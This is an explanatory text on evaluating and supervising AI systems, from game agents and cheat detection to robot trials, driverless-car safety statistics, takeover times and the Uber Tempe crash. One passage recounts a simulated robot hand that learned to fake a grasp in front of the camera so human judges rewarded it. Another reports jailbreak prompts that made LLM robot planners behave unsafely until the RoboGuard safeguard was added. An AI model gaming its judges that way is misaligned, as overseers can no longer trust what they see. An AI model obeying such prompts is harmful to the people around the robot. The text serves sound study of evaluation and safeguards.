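Telling two similar agents apart takes many more comparisons. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) notes that repeating the evaluation might have changed the order of the top three teams. If judges prefer one agent 55% of the time, it takes nearly 400 comparisons, or about 34 hours of work at the 2022 pace, to clearly distinguish that preference from a coin toss.

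The scores also measure an agent only relative to the others in the comparison, so a weak agent can rank first if the others are worse. The 2022 data include a random agent and two human experts, so researchers can see where a new agent falls between them.

Finally, judges can assess only what the video shows. A bad camera angle can hide a failure, as happened when people judged a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

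### What a program can establish about a level

AI systems also make game content, such as levels, characters and artwork. The first thing to check about a level is whether players can complete it. A *solver* can often check this by searching the level's possible states, where a state might include the player's position and the keys they hold. From the start of the level, the solver lists every state the player can reach in one action, then in two, and so on.

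If the solver reaches the exit, its route proves that the level can be completed. If it runs out of new states first, the level is impossible, perhaps because the only key is behind the door it opens. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. The proof depends on the solver having the right rules. If its rules let a character jump five tiles when the real limit is four, it may approve an impossible level. Replaying its route in the actual game catches this mistake.

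A level with a route to the exit can still trap players. A player might use the only key on the wrong door and have no way to continue. To rule this out, the solver has to check that the exit is reachable from every state a player can get into, not just from the start.

Other questions need people to play the level:

| **A program can check whether** | **Playtesting is needed to learn whether** |
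|---|---|
| A route to the exit exists | Players can find it without getting frustrated |
| Every required jump is possible | The jumps are a reasonable challenge |
| Two copies of an AI player win equally often from each side | Both sides feel fair to people of different abilities |
| Every image and sound file loads | The artwork is clear and suits the game |

Suppose a jump works only if the player presses the button during one particular frame, which lasts about 17 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. A solver makes the jump every time, but most people would give up. Designers can add a rule that every jump must allow at least 200 milliseconds, but they need playtesters to find out whether 200 is enough.

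### Finding visual bugs

Many game bugs are visible, such as a character sinking through the floor. Testers look for them in hours of recorded play, and developers are trying to give some of this work to AI models that can interpret images.

VideoGameQA-Bench, a benchmark that Taesiri and colleagues published in 2025, covers nine such tasks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the best model reached only 45.2% accuracy on visual regression, which means checking whether a change to the game has damaged how it looks. Models did better at recognising glitches. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. VideoGlitchBench, a newer benchmark, is closer to a tester's job. It has 5,238 videos from 120 games, and the AI has to describe each glitch and say when it occurs.

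In *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, Lu, Senchenko and Sayle (2026) tested a model on 100 videos of long play sessions, totaling 41 hours. They took 19,738 still frames from the videos and asked the model whether each contained a bug. On average, only half of the frames it flagged in a video contained one. Its accuracy was 72%, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many frames had bugs. If 72% of all the frames had none, a program that always answered "no bug" would be just as accurate.

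Looking through flagged frames is still much quicker than watching 41 hours of video, even if half the flags are wrong. The bugs the model misses are a greater concern. The frames were about 7.5 seconds apart on average, so a one-second glitch could easily fall between two of them. Many bugs, such as a button that does nothing, also can't be seen in a still image.

AI can also help a person check someone else's bug report. *Automated Bug Frame Retrieval from Gameplay Videos Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to rank the frames of a video by how well they matched the report's description, so the reviewer can go straight to the frames most likely to show the bug. A matching frame doesn't establish the cause, though. A useful report also gives the steps that trigger the bug and the requirement it breaks, so a developer can reproduce the bug and later confirm that it is gone.

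### Reviewing suspected cheats

Checking a cheating report is harder because the reviewer rarely learns whether the player actually cheated. An excellent player and a player using an aiming program can look much the same in a replay. Valve's system for the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive is a well-documented early attempt to combine an automatic detector with human reviewers.

Valve first asked experienced players to review reported matches through a system called Overwatch, in which they watched a replay and decided whether the suspect had cheated. They convicted in 15% to 30% of cases, according to *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*, a Harvard student essay. Most reports therefore took reviewers' time without leading to a ban.

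Valve then used the reviewers' verdicts to train VACnet, a neural network that looks for signs of cheating in how people play. VACnet sent suspicious cases to the human reviewers, who still gave the verdict, according to Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*. Valve's John McDonald told PC Gamer that the conviction rate could be nearly 100% for a short time after retraining, until cheaters adapted (*Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*). Reviewers also kept handling players' reports, so that they could spot new kinds of cheating and VACnet could learn from those verdicts. In his conference talk description, McDonald (2018) credits the system with reducing certain types of cheats a hundredfold.

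A high conviction rate means that reviewers usually agree with the detector, but both could be wrong. If reviewers mistake unusually quick reactions for cheating, the detector learns to send them more quick players, and they convict those players too. To correct this, Valve would need cases with known answers, such as matches played on supervised computers at a tournament.

Human review can also disappear without the company deciding to remove it. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* describes a player who built his own AI to judge Overwatch cases. It reviewed 14,782 cases, of which 14,515 (98.2%) ended in a ban "for one reason or another". According to the article, this may not prove much. If nearly all the cases involved cheats, a program that always answered "guilty" would have a similar record, and some of the bans may have come from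 Valve's other systems.

Valve replaced this game with Counter-Strike 2 in 2023, so these accounts may not describe how it reviews cheating today. The calculation behind such a system is the same for any game.

### How many bans are wrong

Suppose a game has 100,000 players and 1% of them cheat. A detector flags 95% of the cheaters and 1% of the innocent players. Human reviewers then examine every flagged player. Of these players, they convict 90% of the cheaters and 5% of the innocent.

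| | **Cheats** | **Innocent players** |
|---|---|---|
| All players | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 990 |
| Banned after review | 855 | about 50 |

Most of the flagged players are innocent, even though the detector flags only 1% of innocent players, because innocent players outnumber cheats 99 to 1. Banning every flagged player would unfairly punish 990 people. Review reduces that number to about 50, so roughly 94.5% of the bans are correct. Review also clears 95 cheats that the detector caught, on top of the 50 it missed.

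The detector makes human review practical. At ten minutes a case, reviewing the 1,940 flagged players takes about 323 hours, while reviewing all 100,000 would take nearly 16,700. The detector also prevents many wrong bans. If reviewers examined everyone with the same error rates, they would ban 900 cheats and 4,950 innocent players.

The share of bans that are wrong depends heavily on how common cheating is. If only 0.1% of players cheat, the detector flags 95 cheaters and 999 innocent players. Reviewers then ban about 86 cheaters and 50 innocent players, so more than a third of the bans are wrong. If a company reduces cheating without adjusting its system, a growing share of its bans will be mistakes.

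The 5% false-alarm rate may also be too optimistic. The detector flags innocent players because something about their play looks like cheating, and that may mislead a human reviewer too. If reviewers wrongly convict 20% of these players, the original example results in 198 wrong bans instead of about 50.

If two reviewers made independent errors, requiring both to agree would lead to bans for about 770 cheats and only two or three innocent players, though it could take up to twice as much review time. Their errors are probably not independent, because both watch the same replay, and a lucky shot that looks suspicious to one will often look suspicious to the other.

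## Testing a robot before it is put to work

A game company can lift a wrongful ban, but nobody can undo an injury. Engineers therefore check a robot in stages, beginning where mistakes are cheap. Suppose an AI model writes the plans for a robot arm that moves boxes from a conveyor belt to a shelf:

| **Stage** | **What a person decides** | **What can pass unnoticed** |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the plan | Whether the steps do the job | How fast and by what route the arm moves |
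| Test the plan against formal rules | What the rules are | Dangers that no rule mentions |
| Simulate the task | Which scenes to run and what counts as success | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Try the robot in a restricted space | When to stop it, and when it may leave | Problems that arise only outside |
| Widen the conditions | What to change next, and how many failures to accept | Rare failures |

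### Reading the plan

The plan for one box might be to move to the belt, close the gripper, move to the shelf and open the gripper. For each step, a reviewer can ask what must be true before, during and after it. Before the gripper closes, a box must be within reach. Afterwards the gripper should be holding the box, and it should never grip hard enough to crush the box. In *SafePlan* (2025), a language model writes such conditions from the user's request, and the system uses them to guide and check the robot's code. The conditions give a reviewer something definite to check, but the model may leave out an important one.

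A written step such as "Move to the shelf" doesn't show whether the arm will go around the aisle or straight across it. Some newer robots have no written plan. They use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so people have to run trials to see how the robot behaves.

### Rules about time

*Temporal logic* is a notation for rules about what happens over time. In this notation, G means "always", F means "at some point", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The rule "never move the arm while a person is inside the zone" becomes:

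G ¬(person ∧ moving)

A program can test a run against this rule one moment at a time:

| **Moment** | **Person in zone** | **Arm moving** | **Result** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Fine so far |
| 2 | Yes | No | Fine so far |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| 4 | No | Yes | Broken |

The result stays "broken" at moment 4 because "always" allows no exceptions. An arm that never moves satisfies this rule, so the engineers also need a rule such as F delivered, which requires the box to reach the shelf at some point.

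Before the arm starts, a program can reject any plan that doesn't check the zone sensor before each movement. But a person may walk into the zone a second after the sensor check, so the system has to keep enforcing the rule while the arm works. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that a check before execution can only accept, reject or rank a proposal. Some systems check each action as the AI proposes it, and *EvoPlan* (2026) applies its rules to measurements of the robot and its surroundings.

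The rule also depends on the sensor. If the sensor misses a crouching person, the program records "no person in zone" and lets the arm move.

### A system that writes its own rules

Writing formulas for every building takes time, so a system called RoboGuard has a language model write them. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe three steps:

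1. A person writes general rules in plain language. In the experiments, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. A language model reads the rules and the robot's current map, then writes formulas about particular places. If a person is standing in region 2, a formula might forbid the robot to go there. This model never sees the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't argue with it directly.
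3. A conventional program tests the proposed plan against the formulas. If the plan breaks one, the program substitutes a plan that obeys them all.

Researchers gave a robot planner instructions designed to make it behave unsafely. In simulation, the most effective kind of attack succeeded 92.3% of the time without the RoboGuard safeguard and 2.3% of the time with it. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings succeeded 5.2% of the time. With RoboGuard in place, the robot still carried out all the safe tasks.

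On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every unsafe plan, but the test used only 35 different hostile prompts, made up of seven requests each worded five ways. A perfect record on 35 independent prompts would support only a failure rate below about 8%, and the evidence here is weaker because the prompts overlapped.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the third step never lets through a plan that breaks the formulas. The failures came from the second step, when the language model wrote the wrong formulas or left one out. In some tests, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

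The formulas also depend on the map. In one real trial the map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no formula about people until the robot found a person. If the robot's cameras had missed that person, the formula would never have appeared. Because the formulas change as the robot explores, nobody can read them all beforehand. But an engineer can prepare some test maps, such as one with a person in a doorway, and check what the model writes for each.

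### What simulation can get wrong

Engineers can repeat a task thousands of times in simulation without endangering anyone. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) ran more than 47,000 simulated trials of two-armed robots and 1,800 real ones. A program scored the simulated trials automatically, for instance by checking whether the centre of an apple was close enough to the centre of a bin. People decided how close counted as success, what the scenes looked like and when a trial ended.

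These choices can distort the results. Two tasks went better on the real robots than in simulation, although the real world is less predictable. The real robots probably did better at turning a mug the right way up because the simulator stopped each trial at a time limit, while people let the real robots finish. When the researchers applied the same limit to the real trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. They have not explained the result for the other task, placing a kiwi in the centre of a table.

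A success rate also doesn't show how a robot fails. In a simulated task with a cup, one control program succeeded 33.5% of the time. In 89 of its 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position. An engineer who saw only the 33.5% might have tried to improve the robot's grip, which wouldn't have helped with those 89 trials.

### The hand that only appeared to grasp

Human judges can be misled too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's opinions of their behaviour. A person watched two short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. A model learned from these choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the robot learned to do whatever that model rated highly. One robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour to make.

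Another robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it moved its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. From that angle, a false grasp looked as good as a real one, so the training rewarded both, and the robot could learn the false one without any intention to deceive.

OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth. A second camera at the side would probably have shown the gap too, but judges would need more time to watch both views. At 900 choices an hour, a judge spends four seconds on each. If a second view adds four seconds, those 900 choices take two hours.

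A physical measurement would give stronger evidence. The robot could try to lift the object, and a program could check whether the object was still ten centimetres above the table three seconds later. This is easy in simulation because the simulator tracks every object's position. A real robot needs a touch sensor, a scale or a carefully positioned camera, which somebody has to maintain. The measurement can also fail to capture the goal, since a hand that pins the object against a wall would pass. Some goals are hard to measure at all, which is why the researchers were using human judgement.

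### From a restricted space to wider conditions

A robot's first real trials should take place where a mistake can do little damage. RoboArena, a network of laboratories at seven universities that tests robot control programs, checks each new program in stages (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). Software first checks that the program accepts and returns data in the right format. A specially trained person then runs it in a few test scenes, ready to intervene if the robot is about to do something unsafe. Other laboratories receive the program only after it passes.

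The tester should record every intervention. If they stop the arm just before it hits the shelf and write down only "no collisions", the arm will seem safer than it is.

Engineers can then add new conditions one at a time, so they know what caused any new failure. The box-moving arm might get unfamiliar boxes first, then different lighting, then a busier room. Toyota's researchers tested some robots at unfamiliar workstations and others with new objects and clutter. The robots did worse on most of the tasks they had been trained on.

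Testing under a wider range of conditions also revealed differences between control programs. The researchers compared programs trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one with programs trained only on that one. Under familiar conditions in simulation, the broadly trained programs were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks. When the lighting, textures or other conditions changed, they were better on 10.

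For the real robots, the researchers chose changes that were easy to arrange and avoided those that caused failure in a large share of starting positions. That makes sense for comparing two programs, because a trial that both programs fail shows little about which is better. But an engineer deciding whether a robot is safe needs to know about the conditions that often cause failure.

### How little twenty trials prove

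If the arm places 18 of 20 boxes correctly, its success rate in the test is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 68% to 99%. An arm with a true rate of 70% would do at least this well in about one in 28 such tests.

If a second arm places 15 of 20 boxes, its interval runs from about 51% to 91% and overlaps heavily with the first arm's. Two equally good arms that placed 33 of the 40 boxes between them would show a gap this large by chance about 41% of the time, so the engineers don't yet have a good reason to prefer the first arm.

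According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that succeeds in all 20 of its trials could have a true success rate of only about 83%. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each program. These figures assume independent trials, but 20 trials run on one afternoon share the same lighting, operator and perhaps hardware fault.

Halving the uncertainty in a robot's measured success rate takes four times as many trials. *RoboLab* (2026) estimates that a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way after 10 trials, and by 10 points after 100. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 points takes about 380 trials.

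Most researchers run far fewer trials. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) reviewed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models. The usual number of trials per condition was 10 to 20, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals.

### Blind trials

Toyota's researchers ran 50 real trials for each task, program and condition. The operator didn't know which program controlled the robot. The operator tested every program, in random order, from the same starting scene before moving on to the next scene, so a change in the lighting was unlikely to favour one program. To restore a scene, the operator moved the objects until the camera image matched a stored picture.

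Operators recorded the results by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials. They disagreed with the original answer about whether the robot had succeeded in 2.31% of cases. Across all the questions, they disagreed in 6.25% of cases. Even simple judgements about a robot contain some errors, which makes small differences between programs harder to detect.

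Fifty trials still leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed small effects and warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

Careful trials can also miss a mistake in how a robot was trained. After the trials, the researchers found that a coding error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the trials on real robots would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller comparison in simulation. The corrected program did about as well as the original under familiar conditions and better under changed ones.

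RoboArena lets test conditions vary so that it can cover more tasks and scenes. An evaluator chooses any task and scene, then runs two programs one after the other without knowing which is which. They score each program's progress from 0 to 100, say which one they prefer and explain why. A statistical model combines these preferences into a ranking.

Atreya and colleagues used RoboArena to rank seven programs from 612 comparisons, each between two programs. To check the ranking, they also had evaluators score the other five programs on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials. RoboArena's ranking matched the one from all these trials better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because its ranking and the full one came from the same tasks.

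As in the Minecraft contests, a program can rank first without being good enough to use. Because evaluators choose their own scenes, it's hard to measure the effect of changing only the camera angle. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) adds that RoboArena reports neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each program.

### Getting more from each trial

Newer methods get more information from the same number of trials. A pass-or-fail test gives a zero both to a robot that drops the box just short of the shelf and to one that never moves, although the first is closer to working. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) score partial progress from 0 to 1 and stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

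The method keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it subtracts the old program's score from the new one's, multiplies the difference by a fraction, adds 1, and multiplies the total by the result. The test ends in the new program's favour if the total reaches 20. If the new program is no better, the total reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, however often the engineers check it. With an ordinary test, checking after every trial and stopping at the first good result produces many more false positives.

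Suppose the fraction is fixed at 0.5, and the new program always scores 0.9 while the old one always scores 0.4. Each pair then multiplies the total by 1.25, and the test ends after 14 pairs. The real method adjusts the fraction as results come in. Snyder and colleagues report that it needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. Someone still has to decide how much credit to give for partial progress, because a robot that almost gets a box onto the shelf still drops it.

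Arkhangelskiy measures how long each success takes and compares it with the time a person needs when controlling the same robot remotely. The best of four models took about seven times as long per operation as the person, and the top two were too close to rank. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reduces the number of trials in another way, by prioritizing pairs of programs whose relative ranking is still uncertain.

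### Rare harms and 275 million miles

Several hundred trials can show whether an arm usually places a box correctly, but they can't show that it will almost never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much driving this would take for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule for samples without an error, showing with 95% confidence that a car is no worse takes:

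3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

A car exactly as safe as a human driver would also be very likely to fail the test. It would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of having none is only 5%. A car ten times safer would pass about 74% of the time.

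Injury rates can be tested much sooner than death rates. Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does no worse than that. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, because a car could avoid most minor crashes and still fail badly in a rare situation.

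### What can stand in for the miles

Simulation is one way to study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but much less useful for mistakes that only the software would make, because records of human crashes don't include those.

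*Near misses*, such as a car braking just in time, are another possible source of evidence because they happen far more often than deaths. But engineers need to know how near misses relate to fatal crashes, and that relationship may differ between people and software. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A formula that estimates deaths from near misses could therefore be wrong for Waymo if it is based on human crashes.

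Minor collisions are the closest thing to near misses in Waymo's public data. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speeds by less than one mile per hour. Waymo says it can't reliably estimate human drivers' rate of such collisions, because people often don't report them, whereas its sensors record them.

The driving record has grown much larger since 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction works out to about 3 crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be luck.

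Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's test, but it doesn't complete the test, which requires those miles to be driven without a death. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo groups them because dividing the miles would make each estimate less certain, but a new version could have a fault that earlier ones didn't.

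The record applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison with human drivers also excludes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Expanding to snowy roads requires new evidence, as does using the box-moving arm outside its test area.

Somebody still has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Waymo makes that decision before releasing new software, using a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each part. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that allowing cars on the road earlier, with less evidence, might help them improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a crash caused by immature technology could turn the public against the whole industry.

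## Supervising robots while they work

A robot that has passed its tests can still encounter a situation that nobody tested, so companies often have a person watch it or step in when it signals for help. To prevent harm, the person must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act early enough for the machine to respond. Researchers have timed these steps most thoroughly for drivers who take over from automated cars.

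### How long an intervention takes

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and reads or plays a game while the car drives itself. An alarm then sounds for an obstacle ahead, such as a crashed vehicle. The *takeover time* is the time from the alarm until the driver deliberately steers or brakes, and the *time budget* is the time from the alarm until the car would reach the obstacle.

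Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), compared budgets of five and seven seconds at 120 km/h. Drivers took 2.1 seconds on average with the shorter budget and 2.9 with the longer one, so those who had more time used more of it. Gold and Bengler also recorded earlier steps for the same budgets. With seven seconds, an intervention looks roughly like this:

| **Step** | **Seconds after the alarm** |
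|---|---|
| The driver looks at the road | 0.9 |
| The driver's hands reach the wheel | 1.8 |
| The driver steers or brakes | 2.9 |
| The car stops, if the driver brakes hard on a dry road | 6.6 |

The car travels about 97 metres before the driver acts and another 62 while braking, for a total of 159. At 120 km/h, a car covers 233 metres in seven seconds, so this driver stops in time. The table has no separate rows for understanding and deciding because they overlap with the physical movements, and a driver may start steering before they have understood the situation.

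The time drivers take to resume control from an automated car varies widely. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies. These means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds.

At 45 mph, an average driver who brakes hard stops about 77 metres after the alarm. With the extra 1.33 seconds, the car needs 104 metres to stop and would hit an obstacle that was 100 metres away when the alarm sounded.

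In a few direct comparisons, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alarm with sound or vibration than to a purely visual one. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slowed drivers' responses by about half a second, but the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links heavier traffic to faster takeovers.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In a study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control from the car when nothing urgent was happening, according to The Irish Times' *Slow 'takeover time' a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*.

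*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) therefore recommends adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. In the experiments it compares, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, and the recommended time budgets allowed 6 seconds more. At 120 km/h, a car travels 288 metres in those 8.65 seconds. A radar with a range of 180 metres gives only 5.4 seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle at that speed, so a longer warning has to come from something else, such as a map of roadworks. But if a warning comes too early, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

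Test drivers on real roads can react much faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average reaction time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. But all these measurements start when the driver gets an alarm or can see the hazard. If a machine fails without an alarm while the supervisor is looking elsewhere, there is no upper limit on how long the supervisor may take to notice.

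### How many robots one person can handle

Some robots need only occasional attention. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can safely work without help, and *interaction time* is how long a person spends helping it. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can handle at once. Roboticists at Brigham Young University developed this measure in the early 2000s.

Suppose a warehouse robot can work safely for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. After helping one robot, the supervisor has 10 minutes before it needs help again, which is enough to help five others. The total is six:

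fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6

Six robots is an upper limit. At two minutes each, they fill the whole 12-minute cycle, so the supervisor never rests, and the schedule works only if the robots need help one after another. Real robots don't need help in such a regular order, and if two need it at once, one waits two minutes.

Queueing theory can estimate these delays. Suppose the times between calls and the times spent helping vary randomly around the same averages of 10 and 2 minutes:

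| **Robots per person** | **Chance that a call finds the person busy** | **Average wait** |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 32% | 45 seconds |
| 4 | 47% | 1 minute 18 seconds |
| 6 | 72% | 2 minutes 51 seconds |

The number of robots one person can safely supervise depends on what a robot does while it waits for help. If it stands still in an empty aisle, a three-minute wait only loses working time, and six robots may be acceptable. If it keeps moving and could hurt someone within 30 seconds, even two robots are too many, because the supervisor will already be busy for roughly one call in six, and many of those calls will go unanswered for more than 30 seconds.

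The table also assumes that the robots need help independently of one another. A wireless failure could stop all six at once, and the last would then wait about 10 minutes. Waymo had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but some first asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo said that the surge of requests had created a backlog, and that the delays had added to congestion.

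### The Tempe crash, second by second

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

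| **Seconds before impact** | **Automated driving system** | **Operator** |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian at about 107 metres and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
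| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Turns the steering wheel |
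| 0 | | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software couldn't predict where she was going. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

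When the software finally recognised the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After that, the software could brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, leaving any emergency braking to the operator. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, less than a tenth of an average takeover time.

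The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no such activity. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start reacting, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

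### What Uber had removed

The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of how the pedestrian might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in an independent track test with a dummy, the car also either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

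Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to the driver, who recorded events on a simplified tablet. This let Uber run more cars, but it removed a second person who might have seen the pedestrian or told the driver to put the phone down.

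Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. In the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. The company had no safety division, and its safety manager was also its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

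After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It changed the frequency of its own radars to solve the radar problem, so Volvo's braking could stay on. It also removed the one-second delay and had the software keep an object's history when the object's classification changed. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

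### Does blaming the operator explain the crash?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human often gets the blame, even if that person had little control over what the system did. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology's reputation while the operator takes the blame.

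Elish's examples include the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over suddenly in a confusing situation. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, although Airbus already knew the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

In the Uber case, the local police chief suggested within days that the company would probably not be at fault and that the operator might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

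The crash fits Elish's argument only in part. The operator couldn't change the software or switch Volvo's braking back on, but she could have watched the road. The NTSB found that her failure to do so was the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Elish wrote before the NTSB published these findings, when it was less clear what the operator had been doing.

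The operator's behaviour explains why nobody acted in time, but not why one person's attention was the only remaining protection. An attentive operator, Volvo's braking or Uber's later software would each probably have prevented the death. Replacing the operator would still have left the next pedestrian dependent on a single driver, and Uber had already caught 18 drivers using phones.

Elish doesn't claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer rather than the technicians, who had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced them to the software after months of work.

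### Three ways to supervise robots today

Current arrangements differ mainly in who has to notice a problem first:

| | **Driver in the car** | **Remote staff for robotaxis** | **Staff for warehouse or humanoid robots** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines per person** | One | Dozens | One under remote control, often more otherwise |
| **Who usually notices first** | The driver | The car, which requests help | The robot's sensors or a person nearby |
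| **If the person does nothing** | The car carries on | The car waits or pulls over | The robot should stop |

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. As in Tempe, the driver may need to notice a mistake without an alarm. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, while the system was in use. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports don't show how often supervision succeeds, because few people file one when they brake in time.

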